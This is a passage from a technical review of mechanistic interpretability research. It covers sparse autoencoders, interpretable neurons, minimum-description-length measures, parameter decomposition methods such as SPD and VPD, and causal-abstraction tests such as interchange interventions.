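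Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may be responsible. Most words are rare, so the input is already sparse, and a random network may preserve enough of this structure for an SAE to find features that stand for single words. Such features are easy to describe. The trained and random models did differ on one measure. In trained transformers, features from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as abstract features should, whereas in random ones they still responded to only one or a few. The study therefore does not show that SAE features of trained models are artefacts. But a high score is poor evidence that training produced the feature, and researchers need to compare it with scores from a random network before relying on it.

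### Features that are not single directions

Even an SAE without these faults would give an incomplete description if some features are not directions. Hewitt cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. If the ring is regular, moving from any day to the next is a rotation of about 51 degrees. A list of seven separate features records which day it is but leaves out the order of the days. Networks that add numbers on a circle use this kind of order by computing with the angles.

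The linear representation hypothesis can still accommodate a ring fairly easily, since linear functions can recover a position on it. Hewitt's own experiments are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They use steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If a vector's length represented intensity, a longer vector would produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model well towards one task but, when added together, steer it towards an unrelated one.

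These vectors came from an optimisation that searched for exactly this behaviour, and the model may never produce such activations on ordinary text, so the experiments don't prove that a model's own features break the rule. They weaken a common argument for the rule, in which a researcher adds a vector, sees the intended change, and concludes that the vector is one of the model's features.

### The return to neurons

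SAEs are worth using only if the network's own units are worse. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they used these neurons to trace circuits from end to end. A sparse circuit has few parts, but a person may still be unable to interpret them. Three publications in October and November argued that people can usually interpret neurons as well.

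To follow their measurements, one needs to know that neurons in recent models differ from those in GPT-2. Each one multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream h and then adds the result, times a fixed vector w, back to the stream:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, w$$

The vectors g and u are parameters, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The activation α can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron changes the residual stream in opposite directions depending on the sign. Researchers can therefore treat the neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

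Cammarata's October essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles of its neurons have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

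Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related things during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process could mistake the neuron's responses for an arbitrary mixture. The superposition account predicts mixtures that really are arbitrary, because unrelated features can share a neuron if they rarely occur together. The two accounts disagree about why things share a neuron, a question Cammarata considers more important than the percentages.

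The best evidence for Cammarata's account comes from image models. The last layer of InceptionV1 contained almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad categories, such as many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things.

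This result also limits the usefulness of neurons as units. A larger network divides "car" into finer categories, much as a larger SAE splits its features. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature as something to which a sufficiently large model would devote a neuron, but if the categories keep dividing as models grow, no particular size is sufficient. Neurons do have the advantage that training fixes how fine they are, so the researcher cannot choose.

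*Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, supports the claim that the mixtures are not arbitrary. It found that polysemantic structures transfer across models with different architectures and training. If each network had packed its features at random, there would be little reason for these structures to match. The paper describes the associations behind them as stable but still not fully intelligible.

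### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, who called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". thezvi quotes one of the essay's examples, a neuron for a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That description may be accurate, but if descriptions can be this elaborate, an ingenious observer could probably find one to fit many arbitrary collections of texts.

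Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on such choices. A lower threshold for weak activations brings in more related meanings. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The result also depends on whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing. For strong activations alone, Cammarata puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures at about 97 per cent, based on relatively small samples. One of the tools also wrongly counted some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated jobs, because it used only the preceding text when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

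For the same reason, as thezvi points out, the 1.7 per cent from 2023 and the later 90 per cent are not directly comparable. The model, the tools and the unit of counting all changed. Cammarata's recount of GPT-2 XL is a closer comparison because it uses the same network. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on its 70 per cent result is only about four percentage points either way, so the definition of "one main meaning" is a much larger source of uncertainty.

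*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use for a unit with one meaning:

- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays one causal role in the computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so two researchers can agree on everything a neuron does and still disagree about how to classify it. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* similarly criticizes the assumption that every variable in a good description of a model has a single meaning, because "single meaning" is itself imprecise.

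### Predicting when a neuron fires

A description that predicts new cases is harder to dismiss than one that only seems to unify old ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested such predictions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP units for each token.

They first tested which activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero in each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Most of the neurons' influence therefore comes from their strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of each neuron's range. This partly justifies ignoring weak activations when judging what a neuron means.

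The remaining 7.8 per cent is still a lot of neurons, and in GPT-2 Small the same share would be about 2,900 for every token. The 2.9 per cent rise in loss is also larger than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly as training computation increases. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, in which loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.05, undoing that rise would take about 1.8 times the computation. This figure is only a rough guide, since the law may not fit this model closely, but it means that researchers cannot dismiss the weak activations as noise.

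Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron's strong activations and which later ones use its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes". A neuron that fires on two apparently unrelated kinds of text has one mode if the same circuit handles both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

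AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description, which reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. A model also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

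The last two tests, guessing the activations token by token and putting them back into the network, are more convincing because they are much harder to pass with a vague description. A judge can fairly easily distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text, which usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. An accuracy of 95 per cent also means less when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires in one passage out of a hundred, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not it fires, only about 16 per cent of the passages the judge picks out will activate it.

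### What a neuron adds to the stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone of the Anthropic Fellows Program and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic judged neurons by their effect on the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John", although it looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it. An automated description of when it activates did not mention the name.

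To read a neuron's vector w as words, they used the J-lens, which builds on a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced in July. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, an informal set of experiments with the technique, outlines the calculation. One nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ, records how the final layer moves, and averages the response over many positions and texts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ, and multiplying by the unembedding matrix W_U turns a vector in the stream into a score for each token:

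$$\text{scores}(w) = W_U\, J_\ell\, w$$

High scores show which words the neuron makes more likely, either immediately or through later layers.

A neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its sign and strength, which allows a direct test of superposition. If two unrelated features shared a neuron, its vector would contain part of each, so whenever it fired for one, it would also push towards the other. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also tested their hypotheses about neurons by switching neurons off and moving neuron outputs to other layers.

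The result is strong evidence against one kind of mixture, but it depends on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they describe as a small part of its processing, alongside much more automatic computation. The lens could easily miss a neuron's contribution to that computation if no token expresses it. The criterion is also more lenient than Cammarata's, because a neuron that responds to unrelated texts still passes if what it adds is coherent.

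Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Networks can therefore hold more facts than they have neurons without packing unrelated ones together, since even 1,000 neurons can form about 166 million combinations of three.

Combinations like these make Nanda's other objection, about completeness, more serious, because correct descriptions of individual neurons may not reveal a fact that several neurons represent together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. It found that explanations based on neurons were both less complete and less interpretable. Cammarata's experiments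 with InceptionV1 suggest that newer architectures may have cleaner neurons, but no comparable result yet shows that neurons give a complete account of a current language model.

Neurons seem to be useful even without a mathematical framework. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

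### Superposition in some places and not in others

The answer may differ between parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained transformers close to full capacity compress features in something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. Linsefors presents this as a current belief, based partly on the theoretical argument that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits.

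Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, 36,864 neurons write into a stream of 768 dimensions, or 48 neurons for each dimension, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The MIT results on output layers are consistent with this, as is the finding that a neuron can have a clear meaning while the stream it writes to is crowded. A researcher who accepts Linsefors's view would describe the MLPs by their neurons and the stream by overlapping directions.

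The neurons might supply those directions. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. The vectors that neurons write could then serve as a dictionary for the stream, without the need to train an SAE or choose a seed. The dictionary would be incomplete, because attention heads also write to the stream. A head applies no nonlinearity to its individual value coordinates, so it has no neurons in this sense, and the 2026 evidence about clean neurons does not extend to it.

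Linsefors's remaining argument comes from VPD, a method that divides a network's parameters, rather than its activations, into simple subcomponents. VPD produced fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. If this count is right, several neurons may sometimes work together as one unit, whereas researchers had expected more units than neurons because of superposition.

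## Simplicity as the test of a good decomposition

Comparing the number of VPD's subcomponents with the number of neurons ignores how complicated each of them is. Bits are a fairer measure. According to the principle of minimum description length (MDL), the best explanation M of some data D is the one that minimises

$$L(D) = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation and L(D | M) is the number needed to correct its errors. The data can be a network's activations, its weights or its outputs. MDL would give researchers a rule for choosing between decompositions if they agreed on what to count.

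### What to count

Suppose a researcher wants to send a colleague the activation vector at one token, using a dictionary of 16,384 learned features, 20 of which are active. Naming one feature takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so an ordered list of 20 takes 280. The order is irrelevant, and leaving it out saves about 61 bits:

$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{20} \approx 219$$

The colleague also needs the strength of each active feature, which adds 140 bits at 7 bits per value. The researcher must send the dictionary too, but only once. If each feature is a direction of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small, and each number takes 8 bits, the dictionary takes about 101 million bits. The features reproduce the vector only approximately, so the colleague also needs corrections.

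Now compare this dictionary, A, with a dictionary B that has 131,072 features but needs only 16 of them per token.

| Bits per token for | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Names of active features | 219 | 228 |
| Names and strengths | 359 | 340 |
| The same, plus the dictionary shared among 10 million tokens | 369 | 420 |
| The same, with the dictionary shared among a billion tokens | 359 | 341 |
| The same, if B's errors are 5 per cent larger | 359 | 395 |

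Which description is shorter changes from each row to the next. The last row leaves out the bits needed to correct A's errors, which both columns share, and adds the 54 extra bits needed to correct B's larger errors to the same precision (768 × log₂ 1.05).

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) made such a comparison for an SAE trained on GPT-2. They calculated that the SAE's description takes 1,405 bits per token with 65 of 25,000 features active, against 5,376 bits for sending the 768 activations directly. They did not count the bits needed for the dictionary, and they acknowledge that the SAE captures only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations. If the errors resemble evenly spread noise, correcting them to the original precision would take roughly another 3,900 bits, eliminating nearly all of the reduction. The SAE's description is much shorter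 only if most of that fine detail does not matter.

They also considered an absurd dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. They calculated that it would need 13,993 bits per token, but they multiplied two terms that their own formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, fewer than the raw activations need. Only the dictionary's size, roughly 10⁶⁰² entries, rules this description out.

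Even so, MDL is a better guide than counting active features. An SAE can lower that count by adding a "red square" feature to "red" and "square". Suppose each property occurs in one input in ten. If the two occur independently, the extra feature reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but slightly lengthens the description, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per input. If eight in ten red things are square, the extra feature shortens the description to 0.69 bits, so it is worth adding. When Ayonrinde and colleagues applied MDL to images of handwritten digits, the shortest description used pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries stored near-copies of whole digits, and denser ones stored small fragments.

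### Dividing the weights

An SAE describes the activations that pass through a network, not the parameters that produce them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the idea of a shortest description to the parameters. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long vector θ and looks for components that sum to it:

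$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

A few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any single input. Each component should also be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few independent directions within each layer.

The toy network that stores five features in two dimensions illustrates these requirements. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and is the sum of five matrices, each with one of the original columns and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is present, the network needs only the first of these matrices. Standard factorisations, such as singular value decomposition, cannot find these five matrices because they divide a matrix with two rows into at most two parts.

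APD searches for such components by repeating two steps. It first runs the original network, uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, and selects the k components with the highest estimates. It then runs the network with only those components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original more closely. Other terms in the loss push the components to be simple and to add up to the original network's parameters.

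On the five-feature network, APD found all five columns, although they were about 10 per cent too short. It also found one component for each of 100 functions in a toy network with 50 neurons, even when those neurons were spread over two layers. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced both problems. Their method, SPD, divides each weight matrix W into subcomponents of the simplest possible kind:

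$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Small auxiliary networks predict how important each subcomponent is for an input x, as a number g_c(x) between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between g_c(x) and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with importance 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with importance 0 may be scaled down by any amount. A penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

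The random amounts are necessary because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes supposedly idle parts together would wrongly classify both as idle. Removing them by different amounts changes the output, which shows that the network depends on each.

SPD recovered the toy network's columns at almost exactly the right length, and it worked on a three-layer network that APD could not handle. But the two methods differed on the output matrix of the 50-neuron network, which APD divided into about 100 parts, one per function, and SPD treated as a single block that the network uses as a whole. The SPD team attributes APD's result to a badly chosen k. That may be right, but both methods have the same three goals, so the goals alone did not determine how to divide the matrix.

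### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this line of work to a complete, though small, language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a project led by the company Goodfire. The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, and they decomposed the roughly 28 million outside the embedding table. Their method, VPD, removes supposedly idle subcomponents at random, but this rarely finds the most damaging combination. VPD therefore also searches for the removal that changes the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

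*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the model uses 9,972 subcomponents in total and needs an average of 205 at each position in a text. Whether this is a short description again depends on what one counts. A subcomponent contains 1,536 numbers in an attention layer and 3,840 in an MLP, so the full set contains between 15 and 38 million numbers and may be longer than the weights it describes. The 205 subcomponents needed at an average position contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, less than 3 per cent of the number in the original weights.

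The short version is also less accurate. The last column below gives how much of the original model's training, as a share of the total, it took to predict text as well as the short version does.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Idle subcomponents weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Idle subcomponents removed | 2.94 | 12% |

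Encouragingly, the number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when the team varied the number available from half to four times the original. VPD resists the splitting seen in SAEs because an unnecessary part causes problems whenever it is partly switched on. This also rules out a decomposition that gives every training text its own component, which would amount to a lookup table.

The experiments also show that a short explanation can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction when all the others are removed. They found a set of six, which raises the probability to 0.895 and also works for "The lady lost". But when an adversary restores chosen amounts of the other subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. A set selected to withstand such interference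 has 150 members and keeps the probability at 0.443. The six are enough to produce "her", but they omit most of the computation, including whatever suppresses the alternatives.

VPD's own robustness is limited. The team measured how far the altered model's predictions were from the original's using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging removal and 40.2 after 320 steps. On the usual definition, a model that gave every token the same probability would score at most about 11. The team does not want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that really are idle. They cannot yet say how much robustness is enough.

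They also used the decomposition to edit the model. Changing one subcomponent's output made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. A conventional fine-tuning method using 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects. The team also admits it picked a favourable case.

In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the method more or less ready for models that people care about. A commenter objected that it seems to rely on each part mattering for only a few tokens, but the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, might be active on many. Someone on LessWrong conceded in reply that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token, but expected less difficulty once their use differs.

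A more basic limitation is that VPD minimises the length of the list of parameters in use, but even a short list can need a long explanation of what the parameters compute together, because subcomponents interact through the network's nonlinear functions. The team calls its measures of simplicity proxies and says the field lacks a principled measure.

### Explanations that fit together

Gauderis and colleagues offer a general theory of what such methods are trying to minimise. They describe a network by a diagram of parts and connections, together with the function that each part computes. An interpretation then consists of two mappings. One assigns an explanation in human terms to each part of the diagram, and the other assigns an explanation to each function. The two must agree:

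$$I_S(\text{part}) = I_C(\text{function computed by the part})$$

For example, a researcher may label an attention head "copies the subject's number" because of its place in a circuit. Someone who looks only at what the head computes should arrive at the same label. If the head instead copies the verb's tense, the two labels differ and the interpretation fails. The two labels could also agree but be empty, such as "a mathematical function", so Gauderis and colleagues also require that each part's function can be reconstructed from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance.

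They divide the length of an explanation into a representation cost, for the diagram and the functions of its parts, and an interpretation cost, for translating those functions into human terms. Only the representation cost is easy to calculate. Their example is a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies animals and colours. At 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per box or wire in the diagram, representing the classifier as a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. A version with several parts, in which the colour calculation also reads from a part of the animal calculation, takes 1,824 bits. A version that fully separates the two calculations takes 1,744 bits.

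The order depends partly on how many bits each box or wire adds to the description. At 75 bits each, the single matrix would have a slightly shorter description than the fully separated version. Choosing this number therefore involves judging how much harder a diagram becomes to read with each additional part.

The main result, the parsimony criterion, concerns rewriting a model M as a model M′ that computes the same function with a lower representation cost. The total cost does not rise if and only if

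$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M)$$

so that the saving in representation at least covers any increase in interpretation cost. This follows almost immediately from the definition of the total. The total is also only an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation, and lowering an upper limit does not prove that the explanation itself became shorter.

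Gauderis and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by assuming a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret. Every compression then improves the total. But constructing such a code requires already knowing which models are easier to interpret, which depends on the reader. They suggest favouring sparsity, few dimensions and hierarchy, which are reasonable guesses.

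The claim that the diagram will stay manageable is based on a theorem that every efficiently computable function can be split into small pieces whose number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A computer can handle a diagram that grows at this rate, but it may still be far too large for people to read.

### Does a short description exist?

All these methods would fail if trained networks had no short description that people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that such descriptions exist. They call this conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism, and consider mechanistic interpretability intractable if it is false. They argue that a network can handle unseen cases only by exploiting regularities in its training data, and that regularities make a system compressible. A network trained on random labels can memorise them but can't generalise, because the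 labels contain no regularities to learn.

The network that adds modulo 113 fits this argument well. A table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. The five frequencies the network uses take about 22 bits to specify, and the rest of the explanation is mostly school trigonometry. But something can be compressible without being understandable, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. Their argument gives a good reason to expect structure in networks that generalise, but a weaker reason to expect that people can follow it.

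Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the search for short descriptions of neural networks is probably misguided. They compare networks to the weather and the brain, whose behaviour arises from a huge number of weak nonlinear connections and which scientists study through large-scale patterns. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, the model itself could perhaps be made orders of magnitude more efficient. They also warn that compression loses the edge cases, which account for much of a model's complexity and often carry the risks. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons than build an account from single neurons and circuits.

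But a useful explanation can be longer than a paragraph. Programmers can maintain systems with millions of lines of code because they can read one function at a time and rely on short descriptions of the rest. The framework of Gauderis and colleagues is meant to produce similar explanations, with parts that people can understand separately and then combine. VPD is an early attempt to find such parts, although 150 of them for one pronoun in a small model is still a lot to read.

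A short explanation would not necessarily lead to a more efficient model, because the procedure it describes can take extremely long to run. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but no computer could find that move by trying every continuation. A network may need many parameters to get an answer quickly, even if what it computes is easy to state.

The argument about edge cases is harder to answer. MDL allows an explanation to list its exceptions, and picking out one input in a million takes only 20 bits. But suppose an explanation fails on one input in a million, and correcting each failure takes 10 bits. The failures then add only 0.00001 bits per input on average, so a method that minimises average description length would gain almost nothing by explaining them, however dangerous they are. VPD's adversary doesn't solve this, because it searches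 for damaging combinations of subcomponents, not for unusual inputs. Researchers could give dangerous inputs more weight, but they would first have to know which inputs those are.

A reader who replied below the essay accepted much of its criticism but blamed the use of single features as the unit of analysis. The reader's team removed 15 features one at a time from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, and 13 of the removals had almost no effect. When the team instead removed groups of features that fire together, three of the five groups had effects two to seven times as large as that of the best single feature. One small study cannot settle the dispute, but it shows that a short explanation may exist even when researchers fail to explain a model feature by feature.

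In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for short descriptions of single weights in a transformer whose weights are mostly zero. Such a transformer should be easier to describe than an ordinary one. Between 12 and 31 per cent of its weights had a single short description that identifies what the weight is used for. The others may need longer descriptions, or may make sense only in groups.

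## When an explanation of a network is correct, and whether there is only one

A short description of a weight or a circuit can be false, so researchers need a test of correctness as well as a measure of length. The most developed test comes from causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In this theory, a simple algorithm explains a network if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding results.

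### What has to match

The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In the network the variables are activations, and in the algorithm they are quantities that a person can name, such as "the sum of the first two numbers". One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if

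$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention i that the maps cover, where N_i is the state the network reaches after the intervention and A_ω(i) is the state the algorithm reaches after the translated one. In the simplest version, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons, and the groups do not overlap. Geiger and colleagues show that every such correspondence comes down to three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and treating different values of a group as equivalent.

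This is a much stricter standard than getting the outputs right. One of their examples is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers a and b with three neurons:

$$\max(a,b) = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)\big]$$

They describe the first two neurons as a comparison that decides which number the network outputs, and present this as a valid abstraction. The description gives the right output for every input, but it fails under intervention. For the inputs 5 and 3, the three neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and for 2 and 7 they hold 0, 5 and 9. If an experimenter copies the first two values from the second run into the first, the network outputs half of 0 + 5 + 8, which is 6.5. The description predicts 3, because the copied comparison selects the second number. A better description, which correctly predicts 6.5, is that the first two neurons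 hold the distance between the numbers, and the network adds this distance to the sum of the numbers and halves the total.

### Swapping a partial sum

The standard experiment is the interchange intervention, which is activation patching tested against an exact prediction. Researchers run the network on one input, called the base, and replace some of its activations with those from another input, called the source. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. They hypothesize that the network first computes a + b, stores the result at some location, and then adds c.

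The network outputs 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3). The experimenter then runs it on the source input (4, 5, 6), records the activations at the chosen location, and copies them into the base run. If that location represents a + b, the copied activations represent 9, and the network should add the base's 3 and output 12.

The answer 12 is weak evidence by itself. Each source number is 3 more than the matching base number, so taking any two of them from the source adds 6. A source with uneven differences, such as (4, 6, 8), separates the possibilities:

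| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

A complete test uses every base with every source, which makes a million pairs for this task. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree:

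$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{x,\,x' \in X} \mathbf{1}\Big[N\big(x;\, L \leftarrow L(x')\big) = A\big(x;\, v \leftarrow v(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here X is the set of inputs, x the base, x′ the source, L the location in the network and v the matching variable in the algorithm. The bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Unlike a probe, the test detects only information that the network uses. For example, the location might also contain traces of c, but if the output always includes the base's c, the network does not read c from there.

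Scores need a baseline, because a location the network doesn't use still scores above zero. In the addition task it would score 6.7 per cent, which is how often two random inputs have the same a + b. For a variable with two equally common values, it would score at least 50 per cent.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* also applies the test to language. The researchers trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not every". A BERT model got 88 per cent right and an older type of network got 46 per cent. Interchange interventions showed that BERT's computation partly matched the tree-shaped logic that had generated the correct answers, and that the weaker network's did not. Such partial matches are common. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural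 Networks* (2025) gives an example from a GPT-2 Small model trained to add three numbers. The paper compares five hypotheses at each layer: that the model has added nothing yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers.

Researchers can also use the test to train a network to have the structure of a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by making agreement with the algorithm under interchange interventions a training objective.

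### Learning where a variable is

An ordinary network may have no group of neurons devoted to a + b. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for directions. The experimenter chooses a layer and a number of directions, k. Let R be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length one, h the base's activation vector and h′ the source's. The swap is then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R^{\top}R\,(h' - h)$$

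so that the activity along the k directions comes from the source and everything else from the base. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. The experimenter finally measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes what researchers found when they used this method on networks trained on a puzzle from animal psychology. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which can be "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two answers. Researchers found no groups of neurons that held these intermediate answers, but they did find the answers after rotating the axes of a layer.

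### When any map is allowed

A rotation is only one kind of reversible map from activations to new coordinates, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

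- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because the map can carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't compute a + b anywhere. Each input produces different activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from them, calculate a + b and write the answer into one coordinate. After the experimenter swaps that coordinate, the reverse map can produce whatever activations make the rest of the network output the required number.

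Most of the conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random parameters almost certainly gives different inputs different representations, and they cite evidence that trained models come close to doing so. The third condition can fail when a model's last layer is so narrow that some words in a large vocabulary can never get the top score, though this seems rare in practice. The last condition excludes untrained networks, but the experiments suggest the problem affects them too.

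In the first set of experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons on the puzzle about pairs. With linear maps, the algorithms that check the pairs matched the network well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network stores its intermediate answers. With a nonlinear map, a ten-layer network, the match was nearly perfect in every layer and so no longer indicated a location. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent even on networks with random parameters. One algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in one step, stayed near 50 per cent with every map. The team attributes this to maps that were still too small.

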